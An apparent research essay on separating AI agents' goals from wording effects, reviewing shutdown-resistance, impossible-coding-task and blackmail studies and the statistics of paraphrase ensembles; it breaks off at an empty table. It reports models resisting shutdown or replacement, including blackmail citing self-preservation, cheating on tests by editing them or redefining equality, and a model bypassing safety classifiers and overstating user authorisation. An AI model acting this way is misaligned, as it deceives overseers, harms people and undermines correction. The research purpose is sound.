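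Other commenters doubted that the original instructions were ambiguous. One compared the situation to a maths quiz where students have been told to let anyone who asks take their pen, and thought it would be odd for a student to hide the pen. The team preferred to compare it to an escape room, where most players would assume that a voice announcing that taking the key will end the game early is part of the puzzle. To check whether Gemini interpreted the shutdown notice in a similar way, they had a language model classify Gemini's reasoning after the notice. Gemini considered whether the notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant episodes under the original instructions, and in 89% of those that followed the warning.

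These percentages are shares of different totals, and correspond to about 31% of all episodes under the original instructions and 14% under the warning. So the warning reduced this kind of reasoning by about half, but reduced the other non-compliant episodes much more. After Gemini was told to comply, most of its remaining failures came with the suspicion that it was being tested, which is neither a survival drive nor ordinary confusion about priorities.

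One commenter suggested that a better experiment would create the competing goal through extra training instead of an instruction, then check whether it still gives way to a later instruction. A team member replied that developers already do something like this when they train models to be harmless, and that models try hard to resist instructions that conflict with that training. If so, whether a goal yields to an instruction depends partly on how the model got the goal, and a goal that came from the user's own message is the easiest for that user to cancel.

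### Programming tasks that only cheating can pass

In the shutdown study, the researchers had to decide which actions counted as misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They took problems from two programming benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. A "one-off" change gives one test a wrong expected answer. A "conflicting" change adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so no ordinary program can pass both. They told agents to follow the specification, so any pass counts as cheating. For each kind of change, they used 103 self-contained puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench.

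They compared four prompts on the conflicting puzzles, all of which included the same ban on modifying the tests, in capital letters:

- Prompt A asked the agent to implement the function as specified and pass all the tests.
- Prompt B dropped the request to pass the tests.
- Prompt C also asked the agent to look for flawed tests and explain them, and stated that a correct program mattered more than passing flawed tests.
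- Prompt D told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor the code to pass it.

GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the tasks under prompts A and B. Under prompt D, o3 cheated on 33%, and GPT-5's rate fell from as high as 92% to 1%, a change of about 7 in log-odds. The prompts made no significant difference to how well the models did on the original, solvable tasks, so the strict wording did not reduce cheating simply by making them worse at programming.

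Because every prompt contained the ban, the comparison can't show what effect the ban had, but GPT-5 and o3 usually cheated in spite of it. Removing the request to pass the tests did not help much, as both models' cheating rates stayed above 85% under prompt B. The set-up still implied that passing mattered, because the prompt showed the models the tests and they received feedback on failed tests after each of up to ten submissions. The cheating under prompt B therefore isn't clear evidence of a proxy goal that the models brought with them.

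Prompts C and D include instructions for what to do when the tests and the specification disagree. Zhong and colleagues tried one wording at each level of strictness in this comparison, and they arrived at the strict wording after extensive prompt engineering to reduce cheating. A wording chosen this way will tend to look more effective than others with the same content, so the drop from 92% to 1% may well overstate the effect of a typical version of prompt D.

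On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a version of the strict prompt reduced cheating much less. GPT-5 cheated in 54% of them, compared with 66% under a looser prompt (a change of 0.5 in log-odds), and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%, compared with 55% (a change of 0.2). With 349 tasks per condition and independent runs, Claude's five-point gap could easily be chance, but GPT-5's twelve-point gap is unlikely to be. Neither prompt was tested in paraphrase, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5's drop came from the added rule rather than from other differences in wording. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate on the one-off tasks was 2.9% in LiveCodeBench and 76% in SWE-bench.

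Changing the set-up reduced cheating on the SWE-bench tasks more than making the prompt stricter did. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for human intervention and ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The strict prompt had already told agents to stop, but the original set-up kept returning their failed submissions with feedback. Much of GPT-5's cheating therefore seems to have happened because it had no recognised way to give up.

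The transcripts also show that models can cheat in ways a ban does not name. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests, which the prompt forbade. GPT-5 and o3 also used three methods that the prompt did not mention. They wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, code that changed its answer depending on how many times it had been called, and objects that misreported whether two values were equal. For example, GPT-5 defined an error code that compared as equal to any text. A developer who counted only edited tests would have missed these methods, and could have mistaken a switch to them for obedience.

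The variety of methods is better evidence about the agents' goals than any single cheating rate. Redefining equality makes sense for an agent trying to get the tests to pass by any available route, but not for one that merely misunderstood whether it may edit the tests. Making the tests read-only gave a similar result. It worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, whose main method it blocked, but did not eliminate the other methods. Misunderstanding still can't be excluded in every case. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified a forbidden result as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misreading of the task.

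### The same comparison across Anthropic's models

Anthropic runs a similar comparison on its own models and publishes the results in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reported that simple prompts sharply reduced cheating in both models (quoted in Taucher, 2025, *System card*, a post on a forum about theorem-proving software). The same prompts had often failed with the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic attributed the difference to better instruction-following.

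More recent system cards measure the effect of a prompt against cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested models with and without such a prompt on impossible coding problems and impossible tasks in a graphical interface. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives the coding figures for Claude Opus 4.7, a later model that Anthropic released in April 2026.

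| Model and type of task | Cheating without the prompt (%) | Cheating with the prompt (%) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0 | 37.5 | −0.31 |
| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5 | 20.0 | −0.88 |
| Opus 4.7, coding | 45.0 | 12.5 | −1.75 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 24.0 | 31.6 | +0.38 |
| Mythos Preview, graphical interface | 13.3 | 3.8 | −1.36 |

When instructed not to cheat, Opus 4.6 cheated slightly less on coding problems and slightly more in the graphical interface. The instruction gives a model no reason to cheat more, so the increase probably reflects chance or some side effect of the added text. The decrease is about the same size and could have the same cause. All six coding figures are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if Anthropic had run 40 attempts per condition. In that case, Opus 4.6 cheated on only three fewer coding attempts with the instruction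 than without it.

The drop for Opus 4.7 is too large to dismiss in this way. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 cheated equally often without the prompt, but with it Opus 4.7 cheated a third as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 probably follows instructions better and has much the same tendency to cheat when no instruction covers the case. If the drop meant that the cheating had been a misunderstanding, Opus 4.7 would have misunderstood far more often than its predecessor, which is hard to believe of a newer model. An operator who can't foresee every shortcut should worry more about the rate without the prompt.

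The comparison is between one anti-cheating prompt and no such prompt, so it doesn't measure how much results vary with the prompt's wording. A developer who changed that prompt between model releases would also be unable to compare results across releases.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, Anthropic still found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that these actions served the user's task and not an independent goal. Commenters on the shutdown study were divided over the same distinction, and there too the model was removing an obstacle to its assigned task.

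### Blackmail, and a rerun with clearer priorities

A commenter on the shutdown study raised Anthropic's 2025 experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, which seemed to contradict the study's conclusion. In the best-known scenario, an agent with access to a company's email learns that the company is about to replace it, and finds evidence that the executive responsible is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. In other scenarios, models could leak confidential documents or let someone die by failing to act.

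Most models still blackmailed the executive when Anthropic gave them no goal and told them that the replacement system had exactly the same priorities as they did. These changes removed the conflict between task and shutdown that explained Gemini's behaviour. Some models reasoned that because they had served the company well, replacing them must be bad for it. Others distrusted the assurance about the new system, or wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up, but could not say how much each contributed.

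Anthropic also added explicit prohibitions to the prompts, using one wording per scenario. The harmful behaviour continued, and Anthropic concluded that instructions do not reliably prevent it.

An independent group later asked whether that conclusion held for every kind of instruction. They copied Anthropic's published code and ran the blackmail, leaking and lethal-inaction scenarios with five kinds of prompt:

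- the original text, unchanged
- repeated warnings not to harm people
- a statement that the model was being evaluated, which it had to acknowledge before replying
- warnings not to harm people combined with a threat of shutdown if the model did harm
- an explicit ranking of the model's goals, in three progressively stricter versions

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 4.1, with four different goal statements and with none. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 runs per model for each prompt. Warnings and threats had little effect. The rankings worked better, and more specific rankings worked better still. The researchers believed further adjustment could bring the rate down to zero.

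The blackmail result agrees with the other two. Gemini obeyed the shutdown notice more reliably when told which instruction took precedence, and GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on the puzzles when told what to do about a flawed test. Instructions that only forbade the act had less effect in each setting, although the warning alone was quite effective in the shutdown study. However, a statement of priorities would work both on a confused model and on one with a competing aim, as would a ban strengthened in steps.

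The instructions about priorities also did better because researchers kept improving them. The DeepMind team revised theirs after seeing how Gemini misunderstood the request, and Zhong and colleagues worked on theirs to reduce cheating. In the blackmail rerun, Gemini 3.0 Pro misbehaved most, treating the scenarios as puzzles and finding justifications for harm. The group read its reasoning and added instructions against those justifications to the third version of the ranking, and the model's rate of misbehavior then dropped sharply. No one revised the simple warnings with the same care, so the comparison partly reflects how much work went into each prompt. Each version also added new content, so none was a paraphrase of another.

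The group found that the choice of goal statement hardly mattered. Models given a goal used it to justify harmful acts, even when it seemed an absurd reason for them. This is a reason not to take the models' explanations at face value. If a model blackmails the executive under two different prompts, citing American interests in one case and global cooperation in the other, the goal it cites probably doesn't determine its behaviour.

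A prohibition could also have worked partly by signalling that the scenario was a test. Claude's reasoning showed that it usually recognised the evaluation even with the original prompt, and the added warnings made this more common. But models told outright that they were being evaluated behaved only slightly better, and their rate of harm stayed high. For the models that did misbehave, recognising a test therefore probably explains only a small part of the improvement under the strictest ranking.

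Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved under any prompt, including the original. The group credited improvements in the two companies' training. The models may instead have encountered the scenarios before, since Anthropic's experiments were widely discussed and its code was public. In either case, the runs don't show how wording affects these two models.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran into the same problem with a different intervention, a way of structuring a model's written reasoning about ethical choices. The study reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario from Anthropic's release. The researchers had committed in advance to reporting that the scenarios could not measure the method, rather than that the method had failed, if no model misbehaved even with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The models refused the espionage outright under both kinds of reasoning.

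In the blackmail scenario, the new method produced longer reasoning, and a limit on reply length cut some replies off before the model had finished refusing. This put more replies in the category for hedged or incomplete answers, which made the models appear less decisive, but every reply that was cut off had rejected the blackmail up to that point. An automatic scorer given only the categories would have recorded a shift in the models' attitude to blackmail. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder scenarios that are less widely known.

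## Why does one reworded instruction not isolate a proxy goal?

Running the developer's two instructions more times would give a more precise estimate of the drop from 40 edits to 14, but it would not separate the effect of the ban's meaning from the effect of its wording.

### Two effects in one difference

Suppose the log-odds that the agent edits the tests, given one particular text, are

x = μ + u

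Here μ depends on what the instruction means and is the same for every paraphrase. The wording effect u is whatever this text adds or subtracts compared with the average paraphrase. It varies between paraphrases with a standard deviation of τ, so τ measures the wording variance on the log-odds scale. If A is the original instruction and B the one with the ban, the developer measures

x_B − x_A = (μ_B − μ_A) + (u_B − u_A)

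The first bracket is the effect of the ban's meaning, which the developer wants to know. The second is the chance difference between the effects of the two wordings. If the two wording effects are independent, their variances sum to 2τ², so the second bracket has a standard deviation of √2·τ, or about 1.41τ.

Every run of text B has the same u_B, so more runs do not average it out. With 100 runs of each text, the developer's difference has a standard error of about 0.35 from chance variation between runs. With 10,000 runs of each, this falls to about 0.035. But if τ is 1, the total uncertainty falls only from 1.46 to 1.41.

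Li and colleagues saw the same limit in OpenVLA, a robot-control system. On one set of tasks, it succeeded 85.6% of the time with its training instructions and 47.6% with a paraphrase. They then had it draw four candidate actions from the same paraphrase at every step and carry out the one closest to the others. Success rose to 58.0%, still 27.6 points below the rate with the training instructions. Repeated sampling removed some noise, but the paraphrase had biased all four candidates.

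No one has measured τ for the developer's agent, so τ = 1 is an assumption. If τ = 1, a drop of one standard deviation lowers a rate of 40% to about 14%, the developer's result, and a drop of two lowers it to about 4%. The table also includes two smaller values of τ. Its last column assumes that wording effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), that the ban's meaning has no effect, and that the developer can run each text as often as necessary.

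| τ | Standard deviation of the gap between two wordings | 40% after a drop of one standard deviation | 40% after a drop of two | Chance that wording alone lowers the log-odds by 1.41 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 32% | 25% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 25% | 14% | 1 in 43 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 14% | 4% | 1 in 6 |

The chance was one in 13 when rewording typically shifted the log-odds by 1 in total. Here each text has a wording effect of that typical size, so the gap between the two texts is typically larger.

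A τ of 1 is plausible for some agents. Kozachek and Srivastava tested two sentences with nearly the same meaning, "No task has been assigned to you." and "There is currently no task for you to complete." Across the four folders, Llama created a file or set itself a task in 17 of 40 runs after the first sentence and in 32 of 40 after the second. The gap is 1.7 in log-odds, which is slightly more than one standard deviation of the difference between two wordings if τ is 1. For large models in long, detailed scenarios, τ is probably much smaller, since paraphrasing barely changed the averages there.

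*Preference Is Not Permission* and *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) both compare the two parts. In the second study, language models played the participants in experiments on people. The researchers tested four prompt designs and wrote one of them in three ways with the same information. In one experiment, DeepSeek V3.2's scores had a range of 1.3 points across the three wordings and 8.1 points across the four designs. In another, the ranges were 13.3 and 24.4 points, so anyone who tried only one wording of each design could easily have ranked the designs wrongly.

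*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studies shopping agents that may buy things without asking. It tests five versions of the user's instruction, ranging from an instruction to ask whenever in doubt to one to simply buy the best match. It also tests 24 rewordings of one instruction that keep its meaning. The five versions vary μ, and the rewordings show how much behaviour changes when only u changes.

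An ordinary significance test does not account for the effects of wording, because it treats the 200 runs as 200 independent observations. The runs are independent evidence on whether these two texts lead to different behaviour, but the developer has only one example of a ban and one of no ban to show whether banning edits makes a difference.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. In biology it typically happens when researchers measure the same subject many times and analyse the results as if each measurement came from a different subject. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, reviewed one issue of a leading neuroscience journal, found the mistake in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%.

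### Errors in both directions

A change in wording can make an agent appear to have a proxy goal that it doesn't have. Suppose the developer suspects that the agent has the goal of passing tests, and adds the sentence "The work is accepted when all tests pass." An agent with that goal should edit the tests more often once the instruction states the reward. The agent edits the tests in 73 of 100 runs, up from 40, and the developer takes this as confirmation. But if τ is 1, that rise is only one standard deviation of the gap between two wordings, so the sentence's meaning may have had no effect.

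Wording can also hide a real proxy goal. Suppose another agent does pursue passing tests, and an average ban lowers its rate of edits only from 40% to 31%. The developer happens to write a ban that works one standard deviation better than average, and sees a rate of 10%. The agent now seems to have mostly misunderstood the task, so the developer considers the problem solved. But users who phrase the ban in their own way will get rates nearer 31%. A ban that worked one standard deviation worse than average would have raised the rate to 65%, as though it had encouraged editing.

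Revising the ban until it works makes the second error more likely. If the developer writes ten bans with the same meaning, tests each many times and keeps the most effective one, that ban's wording effect will on average be 1.54τ below the mean. With τ = 1, the chosen ban would reduce the rate to about 9%, whereas a typical ban would leave it at 31%.

### What a sentence implies about everything else

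A reader who learns one fact from a text also revises assumptions about things the text doesn't mention. So μ, which has stood for the effect of the ban's meaning, can include the effects of these revised assumptions as well as the effect of the ban itself. Survey researchers have studied this problem closely because their experiments also change a sentence and compare the responses.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a text information equivalent if they lead to the same beliefs about the background of the scenario. In their notation,

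B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0)

where Z is the version that person i reads and B stands for that person's beliefs about everything the experiment is supposed to hold constant. If the condition fails, a difference in responses can't be attributed to the one fact that the researchers changed. Random assignment of people to versions doesn't help, because the version itself changes the beliefs.

In a survey experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was building nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy, and others that it was not. The researchers then asked participants what they thought the country had been like ten years earlier, covering ten features such as its region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version, the two groups' beliefs differed on every feature. People who read "democracy" pictured a richer country, more likely to be Christian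 and allied with the United States. If they were less willing to attack it, any of these beliefs could have been the reason.

Language models make similar assumptions. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a grocery customer and decide whether to buy a product at a given price. They used 40 products and 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price. People who answered a similar survey bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first increased with the price and then decreased.

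To find out why, the researchers asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left blank. When the current price was higher, the model supplied higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product. Changing one number had therefore also changed the situation the model assumed. These prices do go together in real shops, so the assumption is reasonable for a model trained on text about them.

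The developer's ban has such side effects too. Someone who reads "Do not edit the tests" may infer that the tests are correct, that other people rely on them, or that someone will check the files afterwards. An agent trying to repair the program might edit less because the tests seem trustworthy, while an agent that pursues passing tests might edit less because it expects to get caught. Both effects are part of μ.

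Järviniemi and colleagues measured one such inference. They estimated how each factor in their workplace scenarios affected the odds that three Claude 4.5 models would write, without prompting, that they were being tested. Goal conflicts and threats at most doubled or halved those odds. Whether someone would review the model's actions and whether the misbehaviour would work had effects of a similar size. A factor meant to show how a model responds to oversight can therefore also change whether the model treats the scenario as real.

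One remedy is to state the background facts explicitly. Dafoe and colleagues tried this with trade, alliances and military strength. It reduced differences in beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not about religion, region or wealth. When the grocery study stated a competitor's price, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a rule that few real customers follow. Adding more personal details improved the predictions up to a point, then made them worse. Telling a coding agent that the tests are correct might likewise draw its attention to them.

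Dafoe and colleagues had more success with a different design, in which the changed fact comes about by chance within the story. In this version, an officer in a fragile democracy shot at the president. In one text the president died and the army took over, and in the other he survived and democracy continued. Because chance decided the outcome, readers could infer little from it about the country's religion or wealth, and the two groups' beliefs were much more alike. But in a study on childcare, readers who learned that they had won a lottery for a free place still held different beliefs about the firm from those who learned that they had lost. The researchers suspected that the losers had inferred there were hardly any places.

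Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, including the fact that the price is random. This improved predictions for every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers will do, which may account for some of the gain. The remedy would also be self-defeating in a test of an agent's goals, because it would tell the agent that it was in an experiment.

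A conclusion can still hold when information equivalence fails. In the survey about nuclear weapons, people were less willing to attack a democracy in all three designs, although differences in background beliefs had been a reason to doubt the original finding. The better design, which included the shooting, confirmed the finding and gave a somewhat larger estimated effect.

### Scenarios tuned until agents misbehave

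Järviniemi and colleagues tuned their scenarios because the first versions typically produced no misbehaviour. They believe such tuning is common in research on misaligned behaviour. It is a legitimate way to show that a model can misbehave, but it biases any later comparison between the tuned scenario and a variant of it.

This is a case of circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In its example, researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons. They then split the neurons by how active they were beforehand, and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet only by chance when first measured, so they would have become more active even without the treatment.

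The same problem arises in a scenario with a threat. Suppose an agent hides a message in 10% of runs of a typical version of a scenario, whether or not the text includes a threat to replace the agent. Researchers write ten versions that contain the threat, run each many times and keep the one with the most misbehaviour. If τ is 1, that version will on average be 1.54 above the mean in log-odds, which is a rate of about 34%. When the researchers delete the threat, they also change the wording. If the new text has a fresh wording effect, the expected rate returns to about 10%. Selection produced the whole fall from 34% to 10%, even though the fall looks like evidence of self-preservation. If the edited text keeps most of the original's peculiarities, the rate will fall less, but on average it will still fall, as the researchers expected.

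Järviniemi and colleagues took precautions against this. They tested each change on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors, with and without threats, and kept it if it raised misbehaviour on average. The changes they kept should therefore not have favoured one setting of a factor over another.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism of research on whether models secretly pursue goals of their own. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, which collapsed after the researcher Herb Terrace found that trainers were unwittingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. They note that the published blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. They also object to treating perfect behaviour as the baseline, since quirks of the input or random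 variation can cause lapses in a model with no bad aims.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control that keeps the structure of a scenario but replaces its menacing story with a harmless one. In the shutdown experiments, a model had to finish its maths problems and also let itself be switched off. In the harmless version, a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it wavers between the desserts as often as the other model wavers over shutdown, conflicting instructions are enough to explain both. The shutdown result would then be weak evidence for self-preservation, even though it would not rule self-preservation out.

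### When one wording is enough

The best defence of testing only one wording per condition is that some effects are far too large for wording to explain. If wording effects are normally distributed with standard deviation τ in log-odds, two wordings with the same meaning will differ by more than 2.8τ only one time in 20. With τ = 1, a rate of 40% would have to fall to about 4% to exceed this threshold. With τ = 0.3, a fall to about 22% would be enough. The warning in the shutdown study raised the log-odds of compliance by 4.2, which exceeds the threshold in both cases.

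In Kozachek and Srivastava's main experiment, assigning a task similarly changed behaviour far more than rewording the prompt without assigning one. Under open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want.", 18.7% of runs produced a file or a task the agent had chosen. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86.0% did, a rise of 3.3 in log-odds. The researchers also tried "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing.", which is just as different in wording but assigns no particular task. The rate was 19% with this prompt, compared with 17% for the same nine models under the open-ended prompts. These are averages over many models, so opposite wording effects in different models could have cancelled out.

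The one-in-20 figure depends on wording effects being normally distributed, and extreme effects may be more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Qwen never wrote that it needed an instruction under one rewording of "Do what you want." and always did under another. That difference is larger on the log-odds scale than the shutdown warning's effect, although neither rewording contained a task. A very large effect in one scenario is therefore strong evidence that the meaning mattered, but not proof.

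Predicting an effect in advance also helps, because it stops researchers from choosing the most interesting comparison after seeing the results. If only wording were at work, a predicted direction would be right half the time, so strong evidence requires many correct predictions. Järviniemi and colleagues published their plan before collecting data. They expected stated goals and goal conflicts to increase misbehaviour, and these factors did so in 92% of the cases in which they had a clear effect on a model in a scenario. Their predictions about oversight, and about whether the act would succeed, held up less consistently. The 92% is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks because 23 models read much the same texts, so a peculiarity in one scenario's wording could have affected many of them in the same way.

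Repeating a test across scenarios helps separate a goal from a wording effect if researchers write the text afresh each time. Suppose they test a ban in six unrelated projects, with six separately written versions, and edits fall in all six. If each wording were equally likely to raise or lower edits by chance, this would happen once in 64 attempts. Pasting the same ban into all six projects gives much weaker evidence, because the sentence may have the same wording effect in each. In all four folders, Llama acted more often after "There is currently no task for you to complete." than after the other sentence, so a difference caused by wording alone also repeated across scenarios.

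Testing a single wording per condition can therefore show that an instruction's content changed an agent's behaviour, provided the effect is much larger than the effect of rewording on that agent, the researchers predicted it before tuning anything, and it recurs in independently written scenarios. It doesn't show which of the content's many implications the agent responded to. The developer's drop of 1.41 in one scenario meets the first condition only if τ is about 0.5 or less. Comparing two texts with different meanings can't measure τ, because the comparison mixes the effects of wording with the effect of the ban.

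## What can a set of paraphrases fix?

To find out how much of the drop from 40 edits to 14 came from wording, the developer needs to estimate τ, which takes several texts with the same meaning. A paraphrase ensemble is a set of paraphrases of one instruction that researchers run and analyse together. Differences in the agent's behaviour across the set show how much wording alone affects it. Averaging over the set cancels most of those differences, which makes the effect of the ban easier to see.

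### Wordings as a sample

The idea comes from psychology, where Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with a thought experiment that Clark borrowed from an earlier author. An experimenter believes that people score higher on some language task with nouns than with verbs. They pick a few of each at random, test a group of people on them, and find a significant difference in favour of nouns. A second experimenter picks other nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference in favour of verbs. Each has good evidence about the words they chose, but neither knows much about nouns and verbs in general.

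Researchers treat a fixed effect as constant, while a random effect varies across the population they want to describe. The two experimenters treated their words as fixed, although other words would have given different results. According to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), psychologists and linguists have since moved to mixed-effects models, which estimate the effect of interest and the variation among words or people at the same time.

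The developer made the same mistake by testing only one wording of the ban. Mizrahi and colleagues called in 2023 for evaluating language models with many prompts, and Faghih and colleagues cite them for the view that evaluation with a single prompt is unreliable.

### Writing and checking the paraphrases

Language models now write most paraphrases for such studies, and they sometimes change the meaning. Faghih and colleagues therefore put every candidate paraphrase through several checks. They found that rewording changed many individual answers but few averages.

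They began with controlled generation, giving GPT-4.1-mini the question and one hint about how to change it for each paraphrase. Some hints were structural, such as reordering the clauses, using safe synonyms or switching between active and passive. Others asked for a tone, such as formal, casual or polite.

The researchers then limited word overlap. They counted the words that a paraphrase shared with the original, divided by the length of the shorter text, and kept the paraphrase only if the result was below 0.8. For example, "Please make the tests pass" shares all four words of the developer's instruction, "Make the tests pass", so it would be rejected. "Get all the tests to pass" shares three of the four, which gives 0.75, so it would be kept. The limit compares each paraphrase only with the original, so two nearly identical paraphrases can both be kept.

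GPT-4.1-mini then judged, yes or no, whether each paraphrase kept the original's intent without adding or removing constraints. A separate, smaller model checked whether the two texts entailed each other, meaning that each must hold whenever the other does. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75 in each direction.

The coding example shows why paraphrases must entail each other. Anyone who follows "Fix the code so that the tests pass" also follows "Make the tests pass", so a one-way check would accept the first as a paraphrase of the second. But someone can make the tests pass without fixing the code, so the second doesn't entail the first.

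Finally, five people judged about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the automatic checks 92.4% of the time on GSM8K and up to 98.0% on the other benchmarks. That is a good result, but if 8% of paraphrases are faulty, a set of eight has about an even chance of containing at least one. Faghih and colleagues needed automatic checks because they had thousands of questions. The developer has perhaps 16 sentences and should read all of them.

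The researchers also tried a stricter filter on GSM8K, keeping a paraphrase only if GPT-5 accepted it too. Agreement with the human judges rose to about 97.7%. They conclude that their findings did not change, which is true of the weaker models. For the smallest Qwen 3 model, the share of questions whose most common result differed from the original result rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. For GPT-4.1, however, it fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and for GPT-4.1-mini from 2.7% to 1.4%. Each drop is about a dozen questions, but together they suggest that a good part of the apparent wording effect in strong models came from paraphrases that had changed the question.

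Even sound paraphrases may not resemble what users write. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Say It Another Way* to paraphrases that a model writes without constraints. With their framework, AUGMENT, they instead gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 explicit rules for five types of change: changing only the prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, writing in a formal style, and writing in African American English. Each paraphrase had to make only the intended change, keep the meaning, and sound natural.

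The researchers compared their automatic filter with people's ratings of 4,452 of these paraphrases. In the table, precision is the share of paraphrases kept by the filter that people accepted. Recall is the share of paraphrases accepted by people that the filter kept.

| Type of paraphrase | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92.6 | 90.0 |
| Prepositions | 88.7 | 90.7 |
| African American English | 82.7 | 76.5 |
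| Synonyms | 66.6 | 90.6 |
| Active or passive voice | 42.6 | 72.4 |

More than half of the voice changes that passed the filter were faulty. The models often altered the sentence without changing its voice, added synonyms or dropped content. The human raters also disagreed more about this type of paraphrase.

Sorting paraphrases by type can reveal effects that a mixed set hides. In a poster by Chataigner and colleagues, unconstrained paraphrasing lowered one small model's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions by 0.2%, while synonyms lowered it by 5.5%. With nine models and five types, a few large gaps will turn up by chance, and some will come from faulty paraphrases. On bias questions about disability, for example, a Gemma model lost 3.5% of its accuracy under unconstrained paraphrasing and 7.3% under voice changes, the type that the filter handles worst.

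For agents, the ALFWorld-Para benchmark similarly distinguishes 29 types of paraphrase. According to its paper, most earlier studies of agents' robustness changed the prompt template, the tools or the environment rather than the user's instruction. The developer should choose types that match how the agent's users will write. If they write in a hurry, with abbreviations and typos, eight polished sentences won't represent their instructions.

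### Placebo rewordings and repeat runs

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compares paraphrases to the placebo in a drug trial. Just as a placebo shows how patients change after taking a pill with no active ingredient, a paraphrase shows how a model's answers change when the text changes but its meaning doesn't.

In their main example, they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them (about 137). When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed its answer to 14.1% (about 130). The gender swap therefore had hardly any effect beyond that of an arbitrary edit, though the first result alone would look like strong evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

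They then reanalysed a study reporting that models' treatment decisions were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When they compared the effects of these changes with the effects of paraphrasing, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. At the usual threshold of one in 20, chance alone could produce about six.

Gender can have an effect even if changing it alters as many answers as paraphrasing does, because paraphrases push answers in all directions while a bias pushes them mostly one way. Yang, Levy and colleagues therefore also tested the direction of the change. They found a small but clear gender bias on a task in which models infer people's occupations from short biographies. The developer's ban should reduce edits, so a test of direction suits it better than a count of changes.

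A placebo should change about as much text as the real change, because larger edits may affect a model's behaviour more. Yang, Levy and colleagues measured the fraction of the text that the gender swap altered and told a model to paraphrase a similar fraction, with up to 50 attempts per question. If no attempt came close enough, they used the closest one below the target.

Because the ban adds a sentence, a suitable placebo is another sentence of the same length in the same place. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated financial agents with assigned personas, used this design. Some agents received their mandate only at the start, others received it again at every step, and a third group received regulatory boilerplate of matching length at every step. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated probability that the agent showed its intended persona was 66.5% with the mandate only at the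 start, 87.3% with the repeated mandate and 62.7% with the boilerplate.

The repeated mandate therefore worked mainly through its content. But the boilerplate moved the agents slightly away from their mandates under all three personas, a shift that was barely significant (p = 0.041). The researchers attribute it to the insertion of any text at that point. However, the boilerplate also described the simulation as being for research and evaluation. In a test of an agent's goals, using a placebo text that mentions the test could change the behaviour under study.

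The remaining control is to run identical text several times. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a researcher who takes one output per prompt will mistake variation between runs for an effect of the prompt. Repeats also measure the repeat-run floor, the amount of variation that occurs when the text stays the same. This floor was close to zero for the refusals that Zhou and colleagues studied but can be high for agents.

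| Batch | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
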